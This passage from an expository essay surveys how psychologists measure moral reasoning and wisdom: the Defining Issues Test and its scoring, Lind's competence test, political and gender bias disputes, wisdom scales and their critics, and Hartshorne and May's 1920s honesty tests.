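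Even if everyone went through the stages in the same order, that wouldn't show that the later stages are better, because predictable changes, such as hair going grey, aren't always improvements. Kohlberg knew this and made a separate philosophical argument that people can use higher-stage reasoning to resolve conflicts they can't resolve with lower-stage reasoning. Anyone who calls a high score an advance is relying on that argument as well as on the interviews.

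### Rating and ranking instead of talking

Interviews are slow and need expert scorers. James Rest, a student of Kohlberg's, published a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), in 1974. According to *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), Kohlberg teased DIT users that the test reminded him of alchemy, because getting a moral stage from a few ratings seemed too good to be true. About half a million people had taken the DIT by the end of the 1990s, and researchers have since given it to AI models.

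Rest's group came to think that the questionnaire had advantages over the interview besides speed. People are poor at explaining how their own minds work, and what they say may echo the interviewer's theory. For example, Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Kohlberg admired, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. It is also easier to recognise a good argument than to produce one, which may be why postconventional reasoning is rare in Kohlberg's interviews but turns up regularly on the DIT.

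The current version, the DIT-2, has five stories where the original had six. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, print one about Mustaq Singh, a father in a famine-stricken Indian village who thinks about stealing food from a rich man's warehouse. It works like this:

1. The test-taker says whether Mustaq should take the food, on a seven-point scale. This answer doesn't count towards the main scores.
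2. The test-taker rates 12 questions about the case from 1 (great importance) to 5 (no importance).
3. The test-taker picks the four most important questions and ranks them.
4. A scorer gives the top-ranked question 4 points, the next 3, then 2, then 1, and adds up the points that went to postconventional questions.

One of the 12 questions is whether it is "only natural for a loving father" to steal for his family. That fits what Rest's group calls the personal interest schema, which combines Stages 2 and 3. (A schema is a general pattern of ideas that people use to interpret a new case.) "Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?" fits the maintaining norms schema, which comes from Stage 4. A question about which values social cooperation will be based on fits the postconventional schema. Rest's group settled on three schemas because answers from large samples fell into three clusters rather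 than six.

The P score is the percentage of all available points that went to postconventional questions. Suppose Ruth takes the DIT-2 and ranks postconventional questions as follows:

| Story | Ranks she gave to postconventional questions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Famine | 1st and 2nd | 7 |
| Reporter | 2nd | 3 |
| School board | 1st and 4th | 5 |
| Cancer | 1st | 4 |
| Demonstration | 3rd and 4th | 3 |
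| Total | | 22 |

Each story is worth 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points, so five stories are worth 50. Ruth's P score is 22 ÷ 50 × 100 = 44.

The newer N2 score has two parts, as the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* explains. One is almost the same as P, and the other is how much lower the test-taker rates personal interest questions than postconventional ones. If Paul also has a P score of 44 but rates a father's love for his family as more important than Ruth does, his N2 will be lower than hers, other things equal.

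A few of the questions are meant to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive. One in the famine story is the meaningless "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Scorers discard anyone who ranks too many of these questions highly or whose ratings and rankings conflict too often. In a sample of 200, the original rules removed 23% of the participants, including 58% of the ninth graders, while the DIT-2's rules removed 4%.

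### Judging the other side's arguments

The German psychologist Georg Lind objected to scoring people by the arguments they prefer. In his Moral Competence Test, people read about a doctor who helps a dying patient die at her request, and say whether the doctor was right. They then rate six arguments for the doctor's decision and six against it, on a scale from −4 to +4. Each side has one argument for each Kohlberg stage. The test then repeats the process with a second story.

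The resulting C score, which runs from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that goes with the stage of the arguments rather than the side they support. If Paul approves of what the doctor did and rates every supporting argument +3 and every opposing one −3, he scores 0. If Ruth rates arguments of the same stage alike, whichever side they support, and rates different stages differently, she scores 100. In *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019) mention Lind's test as one that distinguishes affective from cognitive aspects of moral reasoning.

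The design is clever because partisans can't get a high score just by endorsing arguments for their own side. Hearing the other side fairly also seems closer to wisdom than a taste for abstract principles does. But the formula rewards any consistent preference. Someone who reliably preferred Stage 1 arguments on both sides, such as the doctor's fear of prison, could also score 100. Researchers therefore have to look at which arguments people prefer as well as at the C score, and they need Kohlberg's ordering again to judge those preferences.

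### Scores rise with schooling

The main evidence that the DIT measures development is that scores rise with education. Rest and colleagues gave both versions to the same students and found these averages:

| Group | P score, original DIT | N2 score, DIT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| College freshmen | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| College seniors | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate and professional students | 53.9 | 53.3 |

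Each education level was made up of different people, so some of the rise in scores may come from who stays in education. The top group was 37 dentistry students, 13 seminarians and three doctoral students in moral philosophy, and most ninth graders never enter programs like these.

Studies that follow the same people are more convincing. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) cites a ten-year study in which scores rose both for people who went to college and for people who didn't. It also cites a review of a dozen studies of liberal arts colleges, with 755 students, which found that the average score was 0.80 standard deviations higher in senior year than in freshman year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average senior would score higher than about 79% of freshmen.

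Teaching also seems to help. A review of more than 50 studies found an effect size of 0.41 for courses in which students discuss moral dilemmas, compared with 0.09 for comparison groups. This is encouraging, but the test also consists of dilemmas, so some of the gain may come from practice.

These findings show that something changes with education, but it may not be moral reasoning, since education changes many things. Corcoran and colleagues combined 18 studies with 6,992 participants and found an effect of 0.24 for the relationship between moral reasoning and academic ability. They also describe a dispute about verbal ability. Sanders and colleagues (1995) found that gifted adolescents outscored college freshmen four or five years older, and concluded that the DIT is just another way of measuring verbal ability. Thoma, a longtime collaborator of Rest's, and colleagues replied that DIT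 scores predict outcomes that verbal ability doesn't account for. An effect of 0.24 is too small to support the claim that the DIT is only an ability test, but large enough that researchers comparing, say, lawyers with bus drivers ought to control for vocabulary before drawing conclusions about morals.

### Do better reasoners behave better?

Blasi (1980), in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, reviewed studies that compared moral reasoning with behaviour such as honesty, altruism and delinquency. Of 75 studies, 57 reported a positive relationship. For the DIT, Rest and colleagues cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behaviour had a statistically significant link to scores. (The website of the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, which Rest's group founded, gives the figure as 37.)

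Counts like these establish a link, since chance would produce only two or three significant results in 47, but they don't measure its strength. A correlation of 0.2 is significant in a sample of a few hundred, yet it accounts for just 4% of the differences between people. The clearest effect size comes from a comparison of extremes. *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents* (Stams et al., 2006) combined 50 studies and found that delinquents reasoned at lower stages than other young people, with an effect size of 0.76. That difference is large, but it doesn't show that raising a teenager's stage of reasoning would prevent delinquency.

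Rest never expected moral reasoning to be closely linked to action. In his account, a person who acts morally has to notice a moral issue, judge what would be right, care about doing it more than about competing aims, and follow through. The DIT measures only the judgment. Someone who reasons well about the Heinz dilemma may not notice that a colleague is being bullied, or may notice and say nothing.

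### Answering as a radical

The longest-running dispute about the DIT concerns politics. People who score high on postconventional reasoning tend to be liberal, and people who favour Stage 4 tend to be conservative. Kohlberg and Rest took this to mean that political views partly reflect moral development. The psychologists Hogan and Emler thought it more likely that Kohlberg had taken two adult political outlooks and ranked his own higher. Kunka reports their argument that Kohlberg had a theory of how to reach Stage 6 but hadn't shown that people who develop far enough reach it.

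*The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (Emler, Renwick and Malone, 1983) tested whether conservatives score low on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) because they can't yet grasp postconventional arguments. If so, they shouldn't be able to pick out those arguments on request. Left-wing, moderate and right-wing students took the DIT twice, once as themselves and once as either an extreme conservative or a radical would. Answering as themselves, the left-wing students had the highest postconventional scores. When they answered as a radical, all three groups raised their postconventional scores to the same level. When they answered as a conservative, all three dropped to the same level and their Stage 4 scores went up. Apparently, the right-wing students could choose the "advanced" answers but normally preferred others.

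Other researchers got similar results. Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, tried the method on 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture and interpreted the results as support for Emler. Fisher and Sweeney (2002), in *Morality vs. ideology*, gave the two sets of instructions to separate groups and again found political bias. They warned that research on accountants' ethics, which relies heavily on the DIT, may have mistaken ideology for moral reasoning.

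Defenders of the DIT replied that people can pick an answer without understanding it. The conservative students may have known roughly how radicals talk and chosen whatever questioned the existing order or sounded grand. Kunka grants that Emler's team couldn't rule this out, but points out that if a conservative can get a high score by relying on a stereotype, a liberal can also get one by picking up the right attitudes without understanding the reasons for them.

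An earlier experiment by Rest tested comprehension more directly by having people restate arguments from each stage. Of 16 participants who never reasoned above Stage 4, only one could restate postconventional arguments adequately. Of the 15 who could, 12 used such arguments to some extent. This is decent evidence that postconventional arguments are harder to grasp, although the sample was tiny and the people who judged the restatements already accepted Kohlberg's theory. Conventional reasoners also tended to prefer the postconventional arguments, which is difficult for Emler to explain if those arguments simply express the views of their political opponents. But they preferred them even when they showed no sign of understanding them, which is difficult for Rest to explain too.

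Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, responded to a later version of the experiment. They accepted that new instructions can change DIT scores, but denied that this is direct evidence about validity. They have a point, since people can also fake a personality questionnaire, and their honest answers may still be informative. But it should be hard to fake a high score on a test of ability, just as a bad mathematician can't pretend to be a good one. Emler's students did raise their scores by faking, so a DIT score can't be the limit of how well someone can reason. At most it shows which considerations people find important when they answer as themselves.

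Both sides cite the same correlations. Rest's group reports that the DIT typically correlates at 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes, and counts this among seven kinds of evidence that the test is valid, because they think moral reasoning ought to affect people's views on issues like abortion, free speech and gay rights. They also tried to show that it does so independently of political identity. Among their students, DIT-2 scores correlated at 0.50 with support for civil liberties, and at 0.51 after they controlled for religious fundamentalism and political conservatism. That counts against the claim that moral reasoning and political attitudes are the same thing. However, they measured conservatism with a single question that had five possible answers. Two people who both tick "moderate" can disagree about nearly everything on the civil liberties questionnaire, so some of the remaining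 correlation may still have been political.

The meta-analysis by Corcoran and colleagues, which covers 43 studies, found a much weaker relationship. Across 14 studies and 12,814 participants, the effect size for DIT scores and political orientation was −0.07, surprisingly far from 0.40, and for religiosity it was zero. One likely reason for the gap is that a general political label differs from a position on particular issues. In the 1999 DIT-2 sample, too, no correlation among DIT scores, political self-description and fundamentalism was above 0.28. On this evidence, party identification barely predicts DIT scores and Emler's claim looks too strong, though this doesn't account for the results of his experiment.

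The newest approach is to look for bias in the questions themselves. Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test across different genders*, used a short version of the DIT in which people answer 24 questions by choosing the most important of three reasons. The data came from more than 1,300 students at a public university in the southern United States, about 85% of them women. Han found that Republicans and Democrats with the same overall level of postconventional reasoning were about equally likely to choose the postconventional reason on each question. The same held for men and women and for different religious groups, and the statistical model that fitted one group fitted the others.

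This rules out bias against Republicans in a few individual questions, but not the bias Emler alleged. Han's method compares each question with the rest of the test, so if every postconventional reason appealed equally to liberals because of their politics, no single question would stand out, and the bias would look like a higher level of moral reasoning among liberals.

### Whose idea of the top?

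Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) made a similar complaint about how Kohlberg's stages treat women. Kohlberg had built the stages from interviews with boys, and he placed concern for particular people and relationships at Stage 3, below concern for laws and principles. Gilligan argued that women more often reason in terms of care and responsibility for others, and that his scheme would therefore score a different moral outlook as an immature one.

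Women don't score lower than men, as they would if she were right about the scores. Rest and colleagues cite an analysis in which sex accounted for less than half of 1% of the variation in DIT scores and education was 250 times as powerful. *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults* (1984) found that women scored higher than men and that verbal ability statistically explained the difference.

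But Gilligan's objection doesn't depend on a difference in scores between men and women, because care might deserve a higher place even if both gave it equal weight. The DIT classes concern for maintaining good relationships as personal interest, along with getting a direct advantage for oneself, and someone who ranks such concerns first gets no points for them. The test's N2 score makes this worse, because it rises as people rate those concerns lower.

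Critics from other cultures and traditions also object to the top of the scale. Stage 6 resembles Rawls's theory of justice, which is one theory among many. Kohlberg claimed that his stages were universal, yet interviewers rarely found postconventional reasoning in any country. Some evidence suggests that people outside the United States recognise the order of the stages. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001), 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students sorted statements by moral sophistication and put them in the order Kohlberg predicted. But a more sophisticated statement isn't necessarily right, and neither group's culture is very far from the one that produced the theory.

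Rest's group answered these objections with a more modest position, which they call neo-Kohlbergian. They no longer claim that people move through strict stages one at a time, and they treat universality as a question for research. They also limit the theory to macromorality, their term for how strangers can cooperate fairly through laws and institutions. They agree that loyalty and partiality are virtues in micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. On this view, Gilligan was largely describing a part of morality that the DIT doesn't cover.

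Rest and colleagues also loosened the definition of the top level, postconventional thinking. A view now counts as postconventional if it rests on ideals that people can share, is fully reciprocal and is open to scrutiny. Their examples come from across politics and include the libertarian Robert Nozick and Michael Sandel, whom they class as conservative. They class left-wing "political correctness" as conventional thinking. They also cite a US commission on research ethics whose 11 members could agree about particular cases but not about the principles behind them, and they take this as a reason not to tie the top of the scale to any one principle. One could also ask how much the principles people cite have to do with how well they judge cases.

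The new definition is fairer than Kohlberg's, but it isn't neutral. It excludes fundamentalist religious ethics on the grounds that such views don't leave God's will open to scrutiny. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, Rest anchored the top of the scale to professionals in political science and philosophy, who scored highest in early studies. He didn't set it by following people as they developed.

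### What a high score supports

Suppose Ruth gets an N2 score of 55 and Paul gets 40. That gap is too small to show that they differ. In the 1999 sample, N2 had a reliability of 0.81 and a standard deviation of about 17, which implies a standard error of about 7.5 points for one person's score. Two people's scores would have to differ by roughly 21 points before error became an unlikely explanation. A 15-point gap between the averages of two large groups, however, would be good evidence of a real difference.

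If the gap were 30 points, one could say that Ruth gives more weight than Paul to shared principles, and less to personal ties or existing rules, when she judges problems about how society should work. One could guess that she has had more education and, less confidently, that she behaves somewhat better, though that second guess would be a poor basis for hiring her. The gap would not show which of them Dana should ask for advice, since a marriage and a daughter's future are mostly matters of micromorality.

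To conclude that Ruth is more morally developed, we must also assume that principles open to scrutiny are a better basis for morality than authority or tradition. Many people accept that assumption, and there are good arguments for it. But a devout test-taker who has thought for years about why God's will should come first will get a low score, and no one can tell from that score whether she has thought about it at all.

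## Do wisdom scales measure wisdom?

Someone can choose lofty principles on the Defining Issues Test and still give Dana bad advice. Psychologists who study wisdom have tried to measure something closer to good judgment about life. Some rate what people say about a hard problem, and others ask people to describe themselves.

### What participants do

Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and colleagues developed the best-known rating method, the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, which treats wisdom as expert knowledge about how to live. A researcher describes a problem in a sentence or two, and the participant thinks aloud about it. In one problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and the participant says what she or anyone else should consider and do. Trained raters then mark the transcript on five criteria:

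- factual knowledge about life
- knowledge of ways to deal with life's problems
- awareness of how age and circumstances affect people
- tolerance of different values
- recognition of uncertainty

Swartwood reprints an answer that got high marks. The speaker says that marriage at 15 is usually a bad idea, but that the girl might be terminally ill, have just lost her parents or live in another culture. The speaker adds that one should think about her feelings and how to talk with her, but never says what she should do. "Tell her to wait, and find out what she wants to get away from" might be better advice, but it would probably score low on most of the five criteria.

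The sociologist Monika Ardelt treats wisdom as a kind of personality. People who take her Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale rate 39 statements on five-point scales and receive scores for cognitive, reflective and compassionate dimensions. Agreeing that you try to imagine how you would feel in someone's place before you criticise them raises your score. Agreeing that "ignorance is bliss" or that people make too much of the feelings of animals lowers it. A farmer who agrees with the statement about animals may be mistaken, but marking her as less wise for it takes a side in a moral dispute.

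In early studies of wise reasoning by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues, people thought aloud about conflicts such as the tension between citizens of Tajikistan and Kyrgyz immigrants. Raters looked for intellectual humility, attention to other perspectives, awareness that things may change, predictions that allow for different outcomes, and a search for resolution and compromise. This method was slow, and raters found it hard to be consistent. For the newer Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, participants recall a difficult conflict they had, answer questions that help them reconstruct it, and then report how they reasoned about it. Dana could get a high score for considering her spouse's point of view and looking for a compromise, whatever she decided.

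The Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues, at the University of Birmingham, measures phronesis, or practical wisdom, directly. Its theory, based on Aristotle, divides phronesis into four components: noticing what is morally important in a situation, having fitting emotions, having an idea of the person one wants to be, and weighing virtues that conflict. The Centre's long measure combines existing questionnaires with moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas, participants rate possible actions and reasons, and they score higher the closer their ratings are to those of experts.

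In *Phronesis*, Kristjánsson, Pollard and colleagues (2021) analysed results from 285 adults and 207 adolescents who took the long measure. They expected the adults to do better throughout, but the adolescents did better at moral perception, and the two groups didn't differ on moral identity. Perhaps teenagers really are more perceptive, or perhaps the questions resemble schoolwork. It's hard to know which without another way to tell who notices moral issues.

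### Consistent scores, different rankings

Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, gave the Berlin and Ardelt measures, along with two other questionnaires, to people in Austria. Pairs of student raters agreed only moderately on the Berlin criteria, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.72. But the total of all ten ratings had an internal consistency of 0.85, where 1 means the parts of a test agree perfectly. Ardelt's whole scale had an internal consistency of 0.86, although the figure for its compassionate dimension was only 0.61. Ardelt had also found that people's scores correlated at 0.85 with their scores ten months later. These figures are respectable for psychological tests.

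Yet the two measures correlated at only 0.25. If scores on both follow a bell curve, only about a fifth of the people in the top tenth on one measure would be in the top tenth on the other. Measurement error explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raises the correlation only to about 0.29. The difference between interviews and questionnaires doesn't explain it either. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* cites a correlation of 0.27 between the Berlin measure and another one based on what people say about a problem, and reports that correlations between wisdom measures seldom exceed 0.30. It also raises the possibility that wisdom doesn't exist as a single overarching quality.

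If wisdom is a composite whose parts needn't correlate, each instrument measures only a part and should have a narrower name. Baltes and colleagues did say that their model described wisdom-related knowledge, not wisdom itself. Reporting that "wisdom" rises or falls with age tells readers very little unless the researcher says which measure was used. In the Austrian sample, scores on Ardelt's scale fell slightly with age, while the Berlin scores had no clear relationship with it.

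### Ten components where the theory predicted four

The Jubilee Centre's long measure took about 45 minutes, so McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025) built a shorter one in *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* They wrote 189 questions with help from ChatGPT and gave them to a UK sample of 1,998 people matched to the census for age, sex and ethnicity. They used factor analysis to sort the answers into groups and kept the ten groups that were consistent enough, which left 107 questions that take 15 to 20 minutes. They then tested this version on new national samples of 997 people in the UK and 988 in the US, and 295 of the UK participants took it again two months later.

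| Component in the theory | Component in the data | What participants report or judge | Correlation after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Virtue identification | Which two of four traits matter in a situation | 0.58 |
| Perception | Moral relevance | Whether a moral choice affects their character | 0.45 |
| Perception | Moral irrelevance | Whether an ordinary choice does | 0.37 |
| Emotion | Emotional regulation | How well they would keep their composure | 0.70 |
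| Emotion | Negative moral emotion | How they would feel about doing wrong | 0.68 |
| Emotion | Positive moral emotion | How they would feel about doing right | 0.51 |
| Identity | Aspired moral identity | Whether they aim to become a better person | 0.57 |
| Identity | Moral self-relevance | Whether living by their values matters to their self-respect | 0.60 |
| Adjudication | Moral deliberation | Whether they gather the facts before judging | 0.51 |
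| Adjudication | Moral integration | Whether they combine thoughts, feelings and beliefs | 0.49 |

Each component was internally consistent, with values from 0.73 to 0.93 in the first sample. The correlations over two months were weaker. The paper's summary calls them strong, which somewhat overstates them because wisdom is supposed to be a lasting trait.

The ten-component model fitted the data well in both countries. The researchers then tried to fit the model that the theory predicted, which groups the ten components under the original four and those four under a single quality, phronesis. They couldn't get stable estimates for it in either country. This doesn't refute the theory, since a model that is too complex for the data can fail in the same way. But some components that the theory links were almost unrelated. British participants who said they could keep their composure, for instance,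 were hardly more likely than others to say they would feel bad about doing wrong.

The count of ten components is also uncertain, because some of them may reflect how the researchers asked the questions. All 20 questions about keeping one's composure had the same format, and they came out as one component. The questions about feelings split into those about good deeds and those about bad ones.

McLoughlin and colleagues defend Aristotle with an analogy. A company might set up four departments for four purposes and still achieve all four, even if an analyst later found that the actual work crossed departmental lines. Likewise, the four components could describe what practical wisdom is for rather than how it works. This defence saves the theory, but it means that factor analysis can no longer support it. An earlier and much smaller study had found the four components, and the researchers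 had counted that as support for the theory. On the new evidence, Aristotle may be right about what wise people do, but nobody has shown that phronesis is one measurable trait with four parts. *Wisdom in the digital age* mentions earlier critics who doubted that it was, including Lapsley, who thought a single measure could hardly capture such a philosophical concept.

### Swartwood's argument

Swartwood has a more basic objection, which would apply even if all the scales agreed with one another. It goes roughly like this:

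1. We can be confident that a test measures a high-level achievement, or a component of one, only if the test is tied to clear and representative standards of success.
2. Practical wisdom is a high-level achievement.
3. Success at it means seeing what to do, all things considered, in the case at hand.
4. So we can be confident that a test measures practical wisdom, or a component of it, only if the test is tied to clear and representative standards for decisions of that kind.
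5. Current wisdom tests aren't tied to any such standards.
6. So we can't be confident that they measure practical wisdom or its components.

To support the first premise, Swartwood invents a game called Mess, which people play with chess pieces on a chessboard. No position ends the game. The winner is the player whose moves form the more coherent and beautiful strategy, and people agree that some strategies are better than others but disagree about which. A psychologist could test Mess players' memories or count their years of practice but, unlike a chess researcher, couldn't check either measure against results.

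Swartwood takes a real example from a study of more than 3,000 teachers whose students had been assigned to them at random. A measure that combined past exam results, videos of lessons and students' opinions predicted how well the new students would do. But when raters scored the videos alone for good practice, such as engaging students and giving useful feedback, their scores were poor predictors of how much students learned. One likely reason is that a critical remark can motivate one student and discourage another, so nobody can tell good feedback from bad without knowing the student. Similarly, considering other perspectives is good practice for someone in Dana's position, but whether she does so may be an equally poor predictor of whether she decides well.

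The second premise is hard to deny. Someone might reject the third by arguing that wisdom is something else, such as inner peace or knowledge of human nature. Swartwood doesn't object to measuring those things, but he would point out that they differ from the ability to decide well, which most people hope a wise friend has.

The fifth premise nearly became false. McLoughlin and colleagues' first set of 189 questions included 22 in which people chose a balance between two considerations on a seven-point scale. They tried scoring these answers as right or wrong. One method treated the midpoint as correct, but Aristotle's mean depends on the person and the situation, so it often isn't the midpoint. Another treated as correct whichever answer was chosen by the people with the highest average well-being, which assumes that people who are doing well choose well. None of the 22 is among the final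 107 questions. Only 23 of the 107 have right answers, and those are about recognising which choices are moral ones and which virtues they involve, not about what to do.

Swartwood concludes that the scales measure, at most, prerequisites of wisdom. Knowing how the pieces move is a prerequisite of playing chess well, but beginners know it too, so it doesn't distinguish them from experts. Unwise people can likewise be compassionate or open-minded. A doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings may be very compassionate. Huckleberry Finn could consider every point of view around him and still hand Jim back to slavery.

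The argument is about how confident we can be that a scale tracks wisdom. A scale could track it even if no one could show that it does, just as the best Mess players might happen to have the best memories.

### Which replies are circular?

Defenders of wisdom scales can offer several substitutes for a record of wins and losses. A substitute is circular if relying on it requires already knowing who is wise.

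One way to check whether a wisdom scale measures wisdom is to test people whom others consider wise. Glück and colleagues asked newspaper readers and radio listeners to nominate particularly wise people they knew, and 47 of the 82 nominees took part. On average, they scored higher than the comparison group on all four measures. On both the Berlin and Ardelt measures, the gap was about half a standard deviation, so a random nominee would outscore a random member of the comparison group about 65% of the time. But 38% of the nominees had university degrees, compared with 13% of the full comparison group. Once the researchers allowed for education and vocabulary, the difference on the Berlin measure was no longer statistically significant.

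This was a real test, because nobody picked the nominees for their scores and the scales could have failed it. But it tested whether the scales agree with reputation. Treating that as evidence about wisdom assumes that the nominators can recognise wise people, which is circular. Some of them barely knew the people they nominated. Swartwood notes that students' ratings of their teachers, which are also a kind of reputation, favour attractive teachers and easy courses and don't significantly predict learning. Researchers could discover this only because they measured learning separately.

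Expert consensus has the same problem. Chess researchers can decide which move is best by studying how strong players play, because game results show who the strong players are. Wisdom researchers have no such results by which to choose their experts. If they base a scale on the qualities that experts consider wise, the experts' approval can't confirm the scale. Grossmann and colleagues checked their early ratings partly against the rankings of professional counsellors. Counsellors may be better placed than most to judge wisdom because they sometimes see how a decision turned out. But if that is why we trust them, the evidence comes from those outcomes rather than from expert consensus.

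Testing a scale against later life outcomes avoids this circularity, because we can find out whether someone is healthy or has friends without deciding whether they are wise. McLoughlin and colleagues used people's own reports of how well their lives were going. Together, the ten components accounted for about 32% of the differences in character strengths two months later, 14% in emotional health and 8% in physical health. They had no significant link to financial security. The 32% figure is the least informative, because people who describe themselves as thoughtful will tend to describe their characters favourably too. For emotional health, people's earlier emotional health alone explained 47% of the differences, and adding the ten components raised this to 51%. Ten irrelevant predictors would have added nearly half of that increase by chance.

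A better study could fix the problems with the numbers, but it would still need to measure the right outcomes. For Aristotle, flourishing includes acting well, so a researcher who measured it in his sense would have to judge people's conduct, which would make the test circular again. Measuring health and friendship avoids this problem, but, like the survival of Dana's marriage, they are a poor guide to whether someone decided well, because a wise person can lose their health and their friends.

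Some researchers measure expertise without using outcomes. They compare how finely a judge distinguishes between different cases with how much the judge's verdicts vary across similar ones. This method isn't circular, but its proponents admit that it isn't sufficient, since a chess player can apply subtle rules consistently and keep losing. In ethics, someone would also have to decide which cases are similar, and that already takes moral judgment. They might have to decide, for example, whether lying to a paranoid relative about his medication is like telling children that Santa Claus exists.

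The best reply is to claim that the scales measure only some components of wisdom. This avoids circularity because it requires only an argument that a wise person must have a certain quality, and Swartwood himself accepts that some of the qualities on these scales are probably necessary. Someone who lacks a necessary quality can't be wise, just as someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can't be a strong chess player. A low score could therefore be evidence that someone isn't wise, even though a high score wouldn't show that they are. But the low score has to reflect a real lack of the quality, and Paul might do badly on the Berlin measure simply because he doesn't say much.

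A test could also use decisions that nearly everyone agrees on. One of Swartwood's examples is whether to yell at your partner for calmly raising a concern about money. Such a test would probably identify some very unwise people, but it couldn't rank the rest, because they would all give the same answers.

### Other people's problems and one's own

Even if a scale picked out the people who give the best answers, Glück doubts in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* (2020) that they would always live by those answers. After more than 20 years of studying wisdom, she expects she could answer a life problem in a way that raters would score as wise. Yet in family conflicts and useless meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or at least wants to. She also cites an experiment by Grossmann and Ethan Kross in which people reasoned less wisely when they imagined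 their own partner being unfaithful than when they imagined somebody else's. She expects the gap to be larger when the betrayal is real.

So Ruth's transcript might be a fair guide to how she would advise Dana but a poor guide to what she would do if her own husband had paid the coach. Glück thinks that acting wisely in one's own life also depends largely on handling emotions, because people have to notice their anger or shame and manage it well enough to think. Grossmann's newer scale deals with part of this problem by asking about a conflict from the participant's own life, but it still depends on what people remember and are willing to report. According to Glück, as of 2020 nobody had put people into real difficulties to see how wisely they behaved.

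Besides having the usual problems with self-report, wisdom questionnaires may underrate wise people. Wise people are supposed to know their limits, so they may be slower than others to agree that they are good at reading their own emotions or looking at all sides of a question. If so, the wisest people might get middling scores, and some of the highest scores would go to people who overestimate themselves. In McLoughlin and colleagues' data, people who reported stronger aspirations to be moral tended to be slightly more narcissistic, with a correlation of 0.16.

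Ardelt tries to avoid this problem with statements that a wise person would reject, such as that things often go wrong for them through no fault of their own. But someone could also reject that statement because things rarely go wrong for them. Modesty doesn't seem to make wiser people score lower than others, since the Austrian nominees rated themselves higher than the comparison group on all three questionnaires. It could still make scores unreliable near the top, where researchers would most like to distinguish between people.

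### What the researchers agreed on

In 2020, Grossmann and other wisdom researchers surveyed their colleagues and proposed a common model. Its short definition of wisdom is the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving" (quoted in Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021, *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*). Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Here it includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, considering other perspectives and balancing different interests.

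In the model, researchers who had used very different instruments agreed that this kind of thinking is central to wisdom and that cleverness used for bad aims isn't wisdom. Glück, who criticised the model, also accepts both points. But the journal published nine critical commentaries alongside it, and most of the disagreement was about emotion and morality.

Glück objects that the model leaves out empathy and emotion regulation. In a 2010 survey, 30 wisdom experts rated the importance of these at an average of 8.3 and 8.0 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge was rated highest, at 8.8. She suspects that emotion was left out because the new model kept only what nearly everyone agreed on, and she doubts that this covers all of wisdom. She also questions whether the field needs a common model. It more or less had one in 1999, when the Berlin approach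 dominated, and she thinks research became richer once rivals appeared.

The other complaint is that "morally grounded" is vague. Kristjánsson and colleagues argue this in support of their own phronesis model, but Grossmann has conceded that the idea is "underspecified". This is the more serious problem for measurement. Ruth and Paul could both know their limits, consider everyone's point of view and want what is best for the whole family, yet Ruth would still tell Dana to wait until graduation and Paul would tell her to speak up tonight. A rater using the common model would have no way to score one answer above the other.

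## Can one score say how good a person is?

It's easier to check whether a child copied from an answer key than whether Ruth or Paul gave Dana the wiser advice. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, used tests of observable behavior, such as copying, to measure the character of American schoolchildren. John D. Rockefeller funded their project, the Character Education Inquiry, and Teachers College in New York housed it. Fairchild (2006) reports that 10,865 pupils each spent about four hours on the tests in the main studies of deceit. Hartshorne and May also tested helpfulness and self-control, and published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930.

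### Cheating, lying and stealing at school

Most of the tests gave children a chance to be dishonest when they thought nobody would find out. In one, pupils took an ordinary school test, and the researchers secretly recorded their answers. The next day the pupils got their papers back with an answer key and marked their own work. Any changed answer was a sign of cheating. In another, pupils had to put dots inside small circles with their eyes shut, and anyone who did very well must have peeked. To test for stealing, the researchers handed out boxes of puzzles, each with a coin the pupils didn't need, and recorded which boxes came back without it. To test for lying, they asked pupils whether they had cheated.

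The correlation between honesty in any two situations was only about 0.20, according to *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter on the psychology of character. If scores follow a bell curve, about 56% of the pupils in the more honest half on one test would be in the more honest half on another, compared with 50% by chance. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn specific habits for specific situations rather than a general trait of honesty. Most schools taught virtues on the assumption that a child who became honest in class would be honest elsewhere. May told a conference in 1928 that teachers can't assume this if conduct is specific.

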